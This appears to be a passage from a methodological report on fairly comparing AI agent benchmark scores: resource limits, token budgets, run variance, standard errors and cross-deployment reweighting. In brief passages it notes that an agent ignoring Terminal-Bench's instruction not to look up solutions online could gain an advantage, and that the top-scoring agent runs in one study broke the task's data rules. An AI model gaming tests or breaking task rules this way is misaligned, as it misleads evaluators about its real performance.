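GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash score almost the same when the limits apply, but GPT-5.2 leads by 8 points when they are removed. Gupta and colleagues intended these figures for checking each model against its vendor's published score and advise against using them to compare model families. The figures still show that removing the same limits helps some agents much more than others.

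Published scores often come from a mix of runs with and without the limits. Most vendors that Gupta and colleagues checked report Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores with the limits, but the published scores for Alibaba's Qwen models come from runs without them. Qwen3.6 27B's published 59.3% therefore looks close to GPT-5.2's 62.2%. When Gupta and colleagues ran both models without limits, Qwen scored 56.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 74.6%.

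The official leaderboard for version 2.0 forbids changes to the time, processor, memory and storage limits, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion*. Companies can use other limits in their own reports. For instance, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports 51.0% for its model with 16 GB of memory and six hours per task.

### How Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its limits

Some limits in Terminal-Bench 3.0 were still too tight. Justin Bauer of Snorkel AI, who reviews tasks for Terminal-Bench, reports that agents failed some tasks only because the budget was too small for the work. For version 4.0, the developers used Anthropic's method. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's article, ran the tasks with far more resources than they should need, and the team then chose limits that didn't affect the final scores.

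The new version of Terminal-Bench provides more processors and memory than version 3.0 and gives every task eight hours. Terminal-Bench reports that timeouts and errors have fallen and that the leading models now rarely or never run out of time. Most remaining errors are model refusals or replies that exceed the maximum output length.

Even generous limits can hold back a model that uses unusually many tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 still ran out of time on some tasks and often exceeded its output limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard test, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. A setting that allows longer outputs might have helped, but the testers hadn't switched it on.

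GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scored 0.6 points higher than Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code on version 3.0 but 7.2 points lower on version 4.0. The longer limits may have helped Fable more, but the tasks changed too, so we can't tell from these scores how much the limits contributed to the change.

### Tokens, attempts and reasoning effort

A token limit only affects a comparison if at least one agent reaches it. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger token budgets than testers normally use. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved the average score by 11.7 points, though on only 12 tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, raising it from about 16 to 30 million added 0.3 points. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a small budget can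 hide progress between generations.

When a token limit is tight enough to affect results, it favours models that write less. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six models on mathematics with progressively tighter limits. How well a model kept its accuracy depended more on how few tokens it normally used than on its accuracy without a limit.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, found that token limits can also reverse a ranking. With a limit of 256 tokens per school mathematics problem, Llama 3.3 70B beat GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6%, but with a limit of 4,096, GPT-OSS came first at 94.9%. These were small question-answering tests with older models, but agents can run into token limits in the same way.

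McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit several answers and counted a task as solved if any answer was correct. This raised scores by 6.4 to 17.3 points over the first answer alone, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the gain was 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it didn't. Without that feedback, scoring only the first or last answer, which a real user might have to rely on, lowered results on most benchmarks.

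Results also depend on how a total budget is divided between runs. With the same total number of tokens, ten short runs solved 60.6% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam at least once, compared with 41.7% for one long run. But on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run. A tester who gives one agent ten short runs and another a single long run hasn't treated them equally, even if both use 10 million tokens.

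Reasoning effort is harder to match because each company defines its own levels. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) requests "max" effort from Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 and "high" from ten other agents, and notes that these settings do not equalise computing power. On Snorkel AI's Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both ran at "max", but Astra used 1.5 billion tokens and Sonnet used 19.4 billion. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's results suggest that higher effort doesn't reliably improve accuracy, so a tester can't assume that "max" is each model's best setting.

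### Differences between providers

The same open model can perform differently depending on which company hosts it. Epoch AI found that some providers cut answers off before they reached the advertised limit. One provider didn't receive the reasoning-effort setting through an intermediary service, so GPT-OSS performed the same at all three effort levels. Providers also had more trouble with the newer GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3, which is a problem for evaluators who want to test a model soon after release.

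The programming interface can also affect scores. Epoch AI cites the model developer MiniMax, which reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and a widely used standard one.

Providers may also quantize a model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits, to save memory and money. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) distinguishes this from legitimate software differences and from secretly replacing the model with another. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) adds that providers may change prompts, default settings or safety filters while keeping the model's name.

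*HindsightBench* (2026), which tests decisions about dated events, ran Qwen3.6-27B in three number formats. The 4-bit version gave results close to those of the 8-bit reference, but the more precise 16-bit version failed the stability check on one measure. Although *HindsightBench* is not an agent benchmark, this result is a reason to test the effect of precision instead of assuming that more bits always give the same or better results.

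The load on the model or the test machine can change an agent's results from one hour to the next. Anthropic has noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when demand is high, though it hasn't measured this formally. Gupta and colleagues note that tasks running on the same machine share its network connection, which slows the downloads that most tasks need. *No More, No Less* ran up to 89 containers on a server with 756 GB of memory, an average of 8.5 GB each if all were active. Testers can reduce these differences by limiting the number of simultaneous runs and alternating between agents, so that the agents face similar conditions.

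What an agent gains from internet access also depends partly on its behaviour. Agents in Terminal-Bench 3.0 can use the internet but are told not to look for solutions to the tasks. The benchmark's developers call this instruction "surprisingly effective", but an agent that ignores it could gain an advantage.

The tester must also decide how to count runs interrupted by something outside the agent. *Accelerate Bench* excludes runs that a provider's failure cut short, but scores those in which the agent used up the memory. Gupta and colleagues count every failure against the agent. Either rule can be reasonable, depending on whether the tester is comparing agents or whole services, but the same rule must apply to every agent. Otherwise, a tester can repeat one agent's interrupted runs while leaving another's in the score.

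### The model that plays the customer

In *UserProxyBench* (2026), the same GPT-5.5 agent earned an average reward between 0.644 and 0.796, depending on which model played the customer. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a GPT-4o agent's score on τ-bench's retail tasks changed by nearly 9 points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7 as the customer.

The effects were smaller in other benchmarks. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), the standard deviation across user models was 2.2 points, although the score was 39.2 with GPT-4.1 as the user and 44.5 with GPT-5. *BizAgentBench* (2026) also reports a small spread between user models. In an earlier check, its simulated customer broke the conversation rules in 4 of 50 tasks, for instance by approving several steps at once. A clearer prompt eliminated these errors.

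Each of these experiments changed the simulated customer while keeping one agent fixed. They show that an agent's score can change with the customer, but not whether the ranking of two agents would change. A comparison therefore needs to use the same simulated customer for all agents, though that customer may still suit one agent better than another. Repeating the comparison with a second user model would test this.

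The agent's score doesn't show whether the simulated customer behaves realistically. On *UserProxyBench*'s telecom tasks, the agent scored 0.947 with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 mini as the customer, but Sonnet's simulation scored 0.474 for quality and GPT-4.1 mini's scored 0.737.

### Choosing what should be equal

Even if testers control everything above, they can't equalize time, tokens and money at once, because models differ in speed and price. For example, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both score 58.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with about 1.5 billion tokens, but Astra's test cost $3,300 and Sol's cost $600. The two models tie when compared by token use, even though Sol is clearly better value for money.

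Suppose an operator tests two agents on the same set of network faults. Agent P generates 100 tokens a second at $10 per million. Agent Q generates 25 a second at $2 per million. To keep the example simple, only generated tokens cost money or take time:

| Limit per fault | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 180,000 tokens, solves 60% | 45,000 tokens, solves 35% |
| 100,000 tokens | Solves 50% | Solves 55% |
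| $1 | 100,000 tokens, solves 50% | 500,000 tokens, solves 70% |

P leads by 25 points when both agents get equal time, while Q leads by 5 with equal tokens and by 20 with equal money. All three comparisons are correct. If customers have lost their connection, the operator should compare the agents with equal time and choose P. For a weekly review of old faults, it should compare them with equal money and choose Q. Q may need more than five and a half hours for a fault, but it solves more faults for the same price.

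Giving each agent the same number of tokens suits a researcher who wants to know how efficiently models reason, regardless of current prices and servers, but a buyer rarely has a fixed token limit.

Equal hardware can mean the same computer for the agent to work on or the same computer to run its model. The computer the agent works on should usually match the one it will have in use, because agents need different amounts of memory, as in the Bayesian network task. The computer that runs the model matters to a company that will host the model on its own servers, where a large model may be slow or not fit.

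If a comparison isn't concerned with hardware speed, the tester can base the time limit on the slowest model. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) allows at least 1.5 times as long as the slowest model needs to read the largest amount of input seen in trial runs and generate its full output budget. All agents then have the same limits on tokens and model calls, and a faster server should rarely help an agent finish more tasks.

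When testing the most a model can do, for example to assess whether it could help with a cyberattack, testers should set every limit high enough that it doesn't restrict the model. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range and reporting the whole curve of success rate against budget. Testers can calculate multiple points on the curve from the same runs, because the success rate at a budget of t tokens is the share of runs that first submitted a correct answer after using t tokens or fewer.

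This shortcut assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under the smaller limit. Terminal-Bench 3.0 tells agents their time limit, so an agent with eight hours may spend the first one exploring, while an agent with one hour would start writing a solution sooner. The shortcut also can't recreate a memory limit, because the log of a run with plenty of memory doesn't show what the agent would have tried after a failed installation.

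## Repeating runs and deciding whether a difference is real

An agent that takes the same test twice will usually get two different scores, even if the tester keeps every setting the same. Before concluding that one agent is better than another, the tester needs to know how large a gap chance alone could produce.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this on SWE-bench Verified. They combined three open models with two scaffolds and ran each pair at two temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and at 0 the model always takes the most probable one. Each of the 12 configurations went through all 500 tasks ten times, which makes 60,000 runs. The table gives the average score over the ten rounds and the standard deviation between rounds, in points:

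| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B in nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

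Depending on the configuration, the best and worst rounds were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. According to the paper's abstract, standard deviations exceed 1.5 points even at temperature 0, but this is true of only three of the six configurations. The gap of almost 29 points between Devstral-2's scores in the two scaffolds is too large to be due to chance, but many papers report improvements of 2 or 3 points from a single round, which chance could easily produce.

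A vendor could also exploit the variation by running the benchmark several times and reporting only the best round. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten rounds is on average about 2.3 points above the agent's true score.

Rankings can be steadier than scores if the agents' scores are far enough apart. *Accelerate Bench* ran eight agents three times each, and the standard deviations of their scores ranged from 0.6 to 3.9 points. The same agents came first, second and last in every round, and only agents with similar scores changed places.

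### Why temperature 0 doesn't remove the variation

A model can produce different outputs from the same input even at temperature 0, where they should be identical. Computers round numbers as they add them, and the rounding error depends on the order of the additions. That order can change with the hardware and with the number of requests that the provider processes together. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding error can change which one the model picks.

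*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that output at temperature 0 varied with the type of graphics processor, the number of processors and the batch size. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones nearly eliminated the variation, but people who use a model through a provider usually can't choose 32-bit calculation.

In an agent, one changed token can affect every later step. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on a task from Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then the first run continued with "Let me search" and the second with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, inserted its code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

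Lowering the temperature can also change the agent the tester wanted to measure. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points in nano-agent at temperature 0. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because this may only shift variance from repeated answers to the same question to differences between questions. Suppose a model's chances of answering a set of true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, it gets each question either always right or always wrong, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4.

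### Two sources of random error

A score depends partly on which tasks the benchmark happens to contain and partly on how each run happens to go. If pᵢ is the probability that the agent solves task i, σ²(task) is the variance of pᵢ across tasks and σ²(run) is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). For n tasks with k runs each, the variance of the average score is

σ²(task)/n + σ²(run)/(nk)

The standard error is the square root of this variance, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score. Extra runs shrink only the second term. If someone cares only about these particular tasks, the first term drops out, because the tasks are then fixed, not sampled from a larger set.

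Take 100 tasks with σ²(task) = 0.15 and σ²(run) = 0.09. The second value is realistic, since the standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues measured correspond to values between about 0.02 and 0.16. The standard errors, in points, are:

| What the score should describe | One run per task | Five runs per task | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks of this kind | 4.9 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Only these 100 tasks | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0 |

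A common mistake is to treat five runs on each of 100 tasks as 500 independent results. That gives a standard error of 2.2 points, which is too small for the first row and too large for the second. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Treating all the runs as independent made the intervals about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set.

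Testers should estimate σ²(run) from the results on each task instead of comparing a few total scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that estimates from a few totals can be very inaccurate. For example, *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The totals had a standard deviation of only 0.49 points, which the paper calls relatively low. But the agent solved 17.94% of the tasks in one attempt and 23.89% within two. The difference between these rates, 0.0595, is an estimate of σ²(run). It implies a standard deviation of √(0.0595/300), or 1.4 points, so the six totals were probably close together by chance.

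If a language model grades the runs, it adds its own random error. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), GPT-5.4's score had a standard deviation of 1.21 points across three full repeats. When the grader judged one fixed set of GPT-5.4 runs three times, the standard deviation was 0.95 points. The agent's settings differed between these two checks, so they don't show exactly how much of the first figure came from the grader. Testers can reduce the grader's part of the error without rerunning the agent by grading stored runs several times.

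### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

The two rows of the table above correspond to a distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published as AI 800-3 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The report defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential test items similar to those in the benchmark. An operator that wants to know whether an agent can handle the same 100 routine checks every night needs benchmark accuracy, while a buyer who treats a benchmark as a sample of programming work needs generalized accuracy.

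Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have the same estimate, but their intervals differ. According to the summary on NIST's *New Report* page, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A claim that one agent is "significantly better" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the tasks it applies to.

AI 800-3 also proposes estimating generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields. A simple version assumes that

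log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

where p is the probability that a model answers a question correctly. The analyst estimates an ability for each language model and treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a distribution.

Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 language models and three question-and-answer benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The mixed models estimated about the same generalized accuracy as plain averages, with narrower intervals. They also separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, one set of language models averaged about 83% on both the table-reading and logical-argument parts of BIG-Bench Hard. Their scores on repeats of the same question were more consistent in the table-reading part, but varied more from one question to another.

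The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. A typical mixed model assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve and that a question that is hard for one AI model is hard for the others too. NIST says analysts can check some of the mixed model's assumptions against the data. The bell curve may fit agent benchmarks poorly if agents solve many tasks every time and others never. Even in Zhou and colleagues' simpler test, models either passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Since Keller and colleagues didn't test agents, the gain in precision on agent benchmarks is unknown.

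Any estimate of generalized accuracy, with or without a mixed model, also needs tasks that resemble a random sample from the wider class, but benchmark tasks often come in groups. SWE-bench Verified draws its tasks from 12 projects, and an agent that has good knowledge of one project may do well on all of its tasks. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, calculated the effect of this grouping when only 40 of the benchmark's 500 tasks are run. The score has a standard deviation of 7.1 points with 40 tasks chosen at random and 9.0 points with 20 tasks from each of two projects. The grouped tasks therefore give a score about as precise as 26 random tasks would.

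Grouping has a larger effect when tasks are near copies of each other. Qiu also tested school mathematics problems that the benchmark's developers had generated from templates. The standard deviation was 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points for 100 problems from ten templates. The telecom operators could make the same mistake by testing an agent on 100 alarms that all came from ten outages.

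### Comparing two agents task by task

Suppose agent A solves 64 of 100 tasks and agent B solves 60, with one run per task. If the only available information is these two totals, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.64 × 0.36/100 + 0.60 × 0.40/100) = 6.9 points

This calculation treats the two scores as if they came from different sets of tasks. But both agents had the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. A paired comparison uses this by looking at each task separately:

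| | B solves the task | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves the task | 52 | 12 |
| A fails | 8 | 28 |

Only the 20 tasks on which the agents disagree affect the gap. If a is the share of tasks that only A solves and b the share that only B solves, the standard error is

√((a + b − (a − b)²)/n) = √((0.12 + 0.08 − 0.0016)/100) = 4.5 points

Pairing has cut the standard error by about a third without extra runs, but the 95% interval for A's lead still extends from about −5 to +13 points. A fair coin tossed 20 times would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 8 about half the time. Neither calculation supports ranking A above B.

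A tester needs each agent's result on every task to do this, so leaderboard publishers should release those results. Without them, a reader can use a rule of thumb from Wang, who compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks with one run per task, the paired standard error of a gap is about √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is one model's score and n is the number of tasks. For scores near 80% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so a gap needs to be about 3.5 points before chance is unlikely to explain it. For scores near 58% on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, the gap needs to be about 12 points.

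### More tasks or more runs

Zhou and colleagues found that repeating runs adds little precision. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval around a typical model's score by 14%, and by 23% at most. Wang, however, recommends repeats to detect much smaller differences.

The two results are compatible because Zhou and colleagues' limit applies to a single model's score, while Wang's advice applies to the gap between two models' scores. When both agents attempt the same tasks, much of the effect of task difficulty cancels out of the gap, but the randomness of the runs doesn't. Wang found that in these paired comparisons, runs usually add more noise than tasks do. Zhou and colleagues also used a low temperature and problems that models usually solved either every time or never, and both choices reduce the benefit of repeating runs.

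With k runs of each agent on each task, the variance of the gap is

(ω² + σ²(run, A)/k + σ²(run, B)/k)/n

where ω² is the variance across tasks of the difference between the agents' true success probabilities. In the example of A and B, the top of this fraction is about 0.198 with one run. If σ²(run) is 0.09 for each agent, their runs account for 0.18 of that and ω² is only about 0.018. Five runs per task would cut the standard error of the gap from 4.5 points to 2.3, and ten would cut it to 1.9. A lead of 4 points would be just large enough to stand out from chance with ten runs.

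The same reasoning gives the number of tasks, n, that a test needs. Testers commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of size δ and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no gap. For these targets, Miller's formula is n = 7.85 V/δ², where V is the numerator of the fraction above. To detect a true 4-point gap between A and B, the tester needs about 970 tasks with one run each, or about 180 tasks with ten runs each, which is nearly twice as many runs in total.

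Which plan is cheaper depends on the cost of tasks. For measuring one agent's score, Zhou and colleagues calculate that the best number of runs per task is

k = √(σ²(run)/σ²(task) × cost of a task/cost of a run)

If writing and checking tasks costs nothing, the tester should run as many different tasks as possible, once each. With the variances in the first example, one run on each of 500 tasks gives a standard error of 2.2 points, compared with 4.1 for five runs on each of 100 tasks. But if writing and checking a task costs 100 times as much as a run, about eight runs per task is best.

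A tester who cares only about a fixed benchmark can't add tasks, so the way to gain precision is to repeat runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between rounds, detecting a 2-point gap on SWE-bench Verified takes nine rounds per agent, and detecting a 1-point gap takes 36. These numbers don't account for the error from the choice of tasks, so they are too low for a claim about programming in general.

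Repeats also show which tasks an agent solves only sometimes. In *AgentLens* (2026), one agent's overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 points on a 100-point scale over five rounds, although its results were mixed on 16 of the 32 programming scenarios.

Some companies want to compare agents on a single task of their own. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, asked six agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each agent 52 times. The score was the probability that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. A typical agent's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the average scores of the best and worst agents differed by only 0.0095. Comparisons based on three runs of each agent favoured the worse agent 28% to 44% of the time. Ranking the agents reliably would have taken about 39 to 113 runs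 of each.

A difference can also be real but matter little to someone who will run the agent only once. Switching to a larger model raised the average score by 0.0091, more than seven standard errors, but a single run with the smaller model beat a single run with the larger one 28% of the time. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, including the seven highest-scoring runs, so the highest scores didn't indicate the best work.

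### Errors that more runs leave in place

A margin of error covers only the sources of variation included in the test. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) reanalysed 22,198 runs from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The leaderboard's intervals include only the variation between repeated runs on the same 89 tasks, and they don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The wider intervals suit a claim about models in general, but a buyer who will use the same scaffold as the leaderboard doesn't need to include the variation between scaffolds.

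Collecting more data under one configuration can even make the stated interval less trustworthy. Messing showed this in a simulation of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The simulation used language models as judges and aimed to estimate the average result across three judges and five prompts. The 95% intervals from a single judge and prompt were reasonably accurate with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained that average only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around one judge's results.

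Unequal test conditions have the same effect on a comparison of agents. Suppose two agents are equally good, but one ran under a strict memory limit that lowered its score by 6 points, as strict limits did in Anthropic's experiment. With a standard error of 4.5 points, the 95% interval for the other agent's lead runs from about −3 to +15, so a careful tester draws no conclusion. If the tester adds tasks and runs until the standard error is 1 point, the interval runs from 4 to 8 and seems to prove that the other agent is better. The tester has to run both agents again with the same memory to find out that they are equal.

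## Comparing agents that were tested in different deployments

A tester who suspects unequal memory limits can run both agents again under the same limit. The third telecom operator in the invented case can't do this. It has only the two published scores, and a full comparison needs four:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 82% | Not measured |
| Agent Y | Not measured | 70.5% |

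The published gap of 11.5 points equals X's lead over Y in network A plus the change in Y's score between the networks. It also equals X's lead in network B plus the change in X's score between the networks. X's lead is the same in both networks only if moving between them changes both agents' scores by the same amount. Otherwise there is an interaction between agent and network, so the size of the lead depends on the network, and which agent is better may depend on it too.

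Agent Y might score from 0% to 100% in network A, so X's lead there could be from +82 to −18 points. More runs would reduce the sampling error in the two published scores but would not narrow this range.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule for such cases. Each agent and each setting is a dot, and a line joins an agent to every setting it was tested in. Suppose each setting adds or subtracts a fixed amount from every agent's score, on a suitable scale. The results then determine the difference between two agents if a path of lines connects them. The operators' results form two separate lines, one from X to network A and one from Y to network B, so no path connects X and Y. If Y is 10 points better and network B is 10 points harder, the model still predicts 70.5%, so the data can't rule this out.

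A Bayesian model will still produce an estimate for two unconnected agents, but Hardy and colleagues warn that this estimate rests on the model's prior assumptions and not on evidence.

### Solving the two-operator case

Suppose the two networks differ only in their mix of faults. Easy faults make up 80% of the test in network A and 30% in network B, and both operators mean the same thing by "easy". They also publish each agent's success rate on each kind of fault, which is enough to calculate the missing scores:

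| | Easy faults | Hard faults | Network A (80% easy) | Network B (30% easy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 90% | 50% | **82%** | 62% |
| Agent Y | 95% | 60% | 88% | **70.5%** |
| Y's lead in points | 5 | 10 | 6 | 8.5 |

Agent Y is better at both kinds of fault and would score higher in either network. Its published score is lower only because it faced many more hard faults. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

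There is also a small interaction between agent and network. X's success rate is 40 points lower on hard faults than on easy ones, and Y's is 35 points lower. The share of easy faults is 50 percentage points lower in Network B, so moving there lowers X's overall success rate by 20 points and Y's by 17.5.

In practice, the operators may not have results for each kind of fault, or may not agree on what "easy" means. They have four ways to make the comparison, listed here from strongest to weakest:

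| Remedy | Main assumption | Y's estimated lead |
|---|---|---|
| Run both agents in both networks | Within each network, both agents get the same conditions | 6 points in A, 8.5 in B |
| Run both agents on one shared set of tasks | The shared tasks resemble the faults in the network of interest | 7.5 points if half the tasks are easy |
| Reweight the existing results by kind of task | An agent's success rate on each kind is the same in both networks | 6 points in A, 8.5 in B |
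| Run a reference agent in both networks | Moving between networks changes every agent's score equally | 13.5 points |

Reweighting gives the exact answer here because the invented case satisfies its assumption. Real networks may not.

### Running both agents in both networks

A crossed design runs every agent in every setting. It fills in the two empty cells directly, so nobody has to model how the networks differ. Both agents must face the same conditions within a network, but the equipment and even the grader can differ between networks. However, this design takes twice as many runs, and each operator has to let another vendor's agent into its network.

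Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, used a crossed design to find out how much an agent's surroundings matter. They built a simulated pharmaceutical company from a real company's records and tested three agents on eight office tasks. In one environment, the agent had all the files that an employee in that job could see, which meant hundreds of files. In the other, it had only the files that an expert had picked for the task, typically nine. The tasks and grading stayed the same across 192 runs. The scores are the share of grading criteria that each agent met:

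| | All files | Expert's selection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.5% | 85.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 65.3% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.7% | 66.7% |

The agents ranked in the same order in both environments, but Grok gained about twice as much as the others from the expert's selection of files. This cut its gap to Opus from 14.2 points to 7.7. Hua and Lian think Opus led by more with all the files mainly because it was better at finding the relevant ones. There were only eight tasks, so some of the difference in gains may be due to chance.

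These results show how the telecom operators' mistake could happen with real data. Grok led Sol by 5.6 points when both had all the files and by 11.4 when both had the expert's selection. But if one tester had run Grok with all the files and another had run Sol with the selection, Sol would have appeared to lead by 1.4 points.

Rankings can also be fairly stable. *NetConfArena* (2026), a benchmark of network configuration, compared the overall ranking of eight agent setups with their ranking in each of 16 task groups. The correlations suggested that the ranking was stable, although scores varied even between versions of the same task. But the groups all belong to one benchmark, so they probably differ less than two companies' networks do. The models also differ widely in strength, from the small Qwen3-8B to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which helps keep the ranking stable.

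*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a larger crossed study, Exgentic, in which Bandel and colleagues compare five agent designs and five models across six benchmarks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is only partly crossed. Hardy and colleagues count 54 models in its data, treating the same model at different reasoning efforts as different models. Only nine appear on all nine benchmarks, but shared models and scaffolds still connect all the results. None of these studies ran the same agents in the live systems of two separate organisations.

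Hardy and colleagues also calculated whether a fixed number of tasks is better spent in one setting or in several. They measured reliability, which is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from lasting differences between models. In simplified form,

reliability = V(model) / (V(model) + V(model × setting)/s + V(other)/(s × n))

where V stands for variance, s is the number of settings and n is the number of tasks in each. More tasks shrink only the last term, while more settings shrink both of the last two. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. These figures are for ranking models across varied public benchmarks, so they don't apply directly to telecom networks. But if an operator can afford 200 runs per agent and wants a conclusion that holds beyond one network, the formula favours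 100 runs in each of two networks over 200 in one.

### Giving both agents the same tasks

If the operators won't let each other's agents into their networks, they can export recorded faults and run both agents on them in one test environment. This gives a sound comparison on those faults. To apply the result to network A, the operators must assume that the exported faults resemble those that occur there. The set should contain enough faults of each kind to report results for each kind separately, so that readers can reweight them for a different mix of faults.

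If an engineer exports a fault as a task with only the relevant logs, the agent no longer has to search for them. In Hua and Lian's experiment, agents read the necessary evidence for 72.8% of the criteria when they had all the files and for 90.4% when they had an expert's selection. A shared test with preselected logs could therefore hide the advantage of an agent that searches well. The result also depends on who selects the files. Switching between two experts' selections for the same task changed the score by 6.6 points on average.

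The operators should run the shared tasks in one place, because a task can become easier or harder when it is run somewhere else. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) examined translated versions of MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems. Depending on the language, 34% to 63% of the tested problems differed significantly in difficulty from the English version, even after a correction for overall differences between languages. These were language model questions, not agent tasks, but the difficulty of a recorded fault could also change if someone replays it on different equipment.

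### Reweighting results by kind of task

Reweighting needs no new runs. To estimate agent X's score in network B, multiply its success rate on each kind of fault by that kind's share of the faults in network B, and add the results:

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 50% = 62%

Agent Y has the higher success rate on both kinds of fault, so its overall rate is higher than X's for any mix of the two. The third operator can therefore prefer Y on success rate without knowing its own mix, provided that the rates on each kind also hold in its network.

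If each agent were better at one kind of fault, the operator could calculate the mix of faults at which their ranking changes. Suppose X solved 97% of easy faults instead of 90%. It would lead Y by 2 percentage points on easy faults and trail by 10 on hard ones, so X would rank first only if more than about 83% of the faults were easy. Huang uses the same idea to measure how much a benchmark's task mix would have to change for the leader to lose first place.

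Huang also reweighted SWE-bench Verified so that each of its 12 software projects counted equally, which moved scores by up to 12 points. One submission fell from 79.2% to 76.8% and another from 78.8% to 78.0%. This reversed their order, although the gap between them was well within the margin of error both before and after. In a simulation with known true scores, reweighting reduced the average error from 1.84 points to 1.28.

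The weak point is assuming that an agent's success rate on each kind of task is the same in both settings. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, study when this kind of assumption is justified. They call a result transportable if it can be calculated for a new population from an experiment done elsewhere and observations of that population. In their example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can weight the Los Angeles result for each age by that age's share of New York's population. This is the calculation used above, with age groups in place of kinds of fault.

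Now suppose the researchers know people's language skills but not their ages. Skill doesn't change the treatment's effect, but it is related to age, which does. If the cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers learn languages earlier, the researchers should use the Los Angeles result unchanged. If New Yorkers have different skills because they are older, some reweighting may be necessary. The data on skills look the same in both cases, so the researchers have to know why skills differ between the cities.

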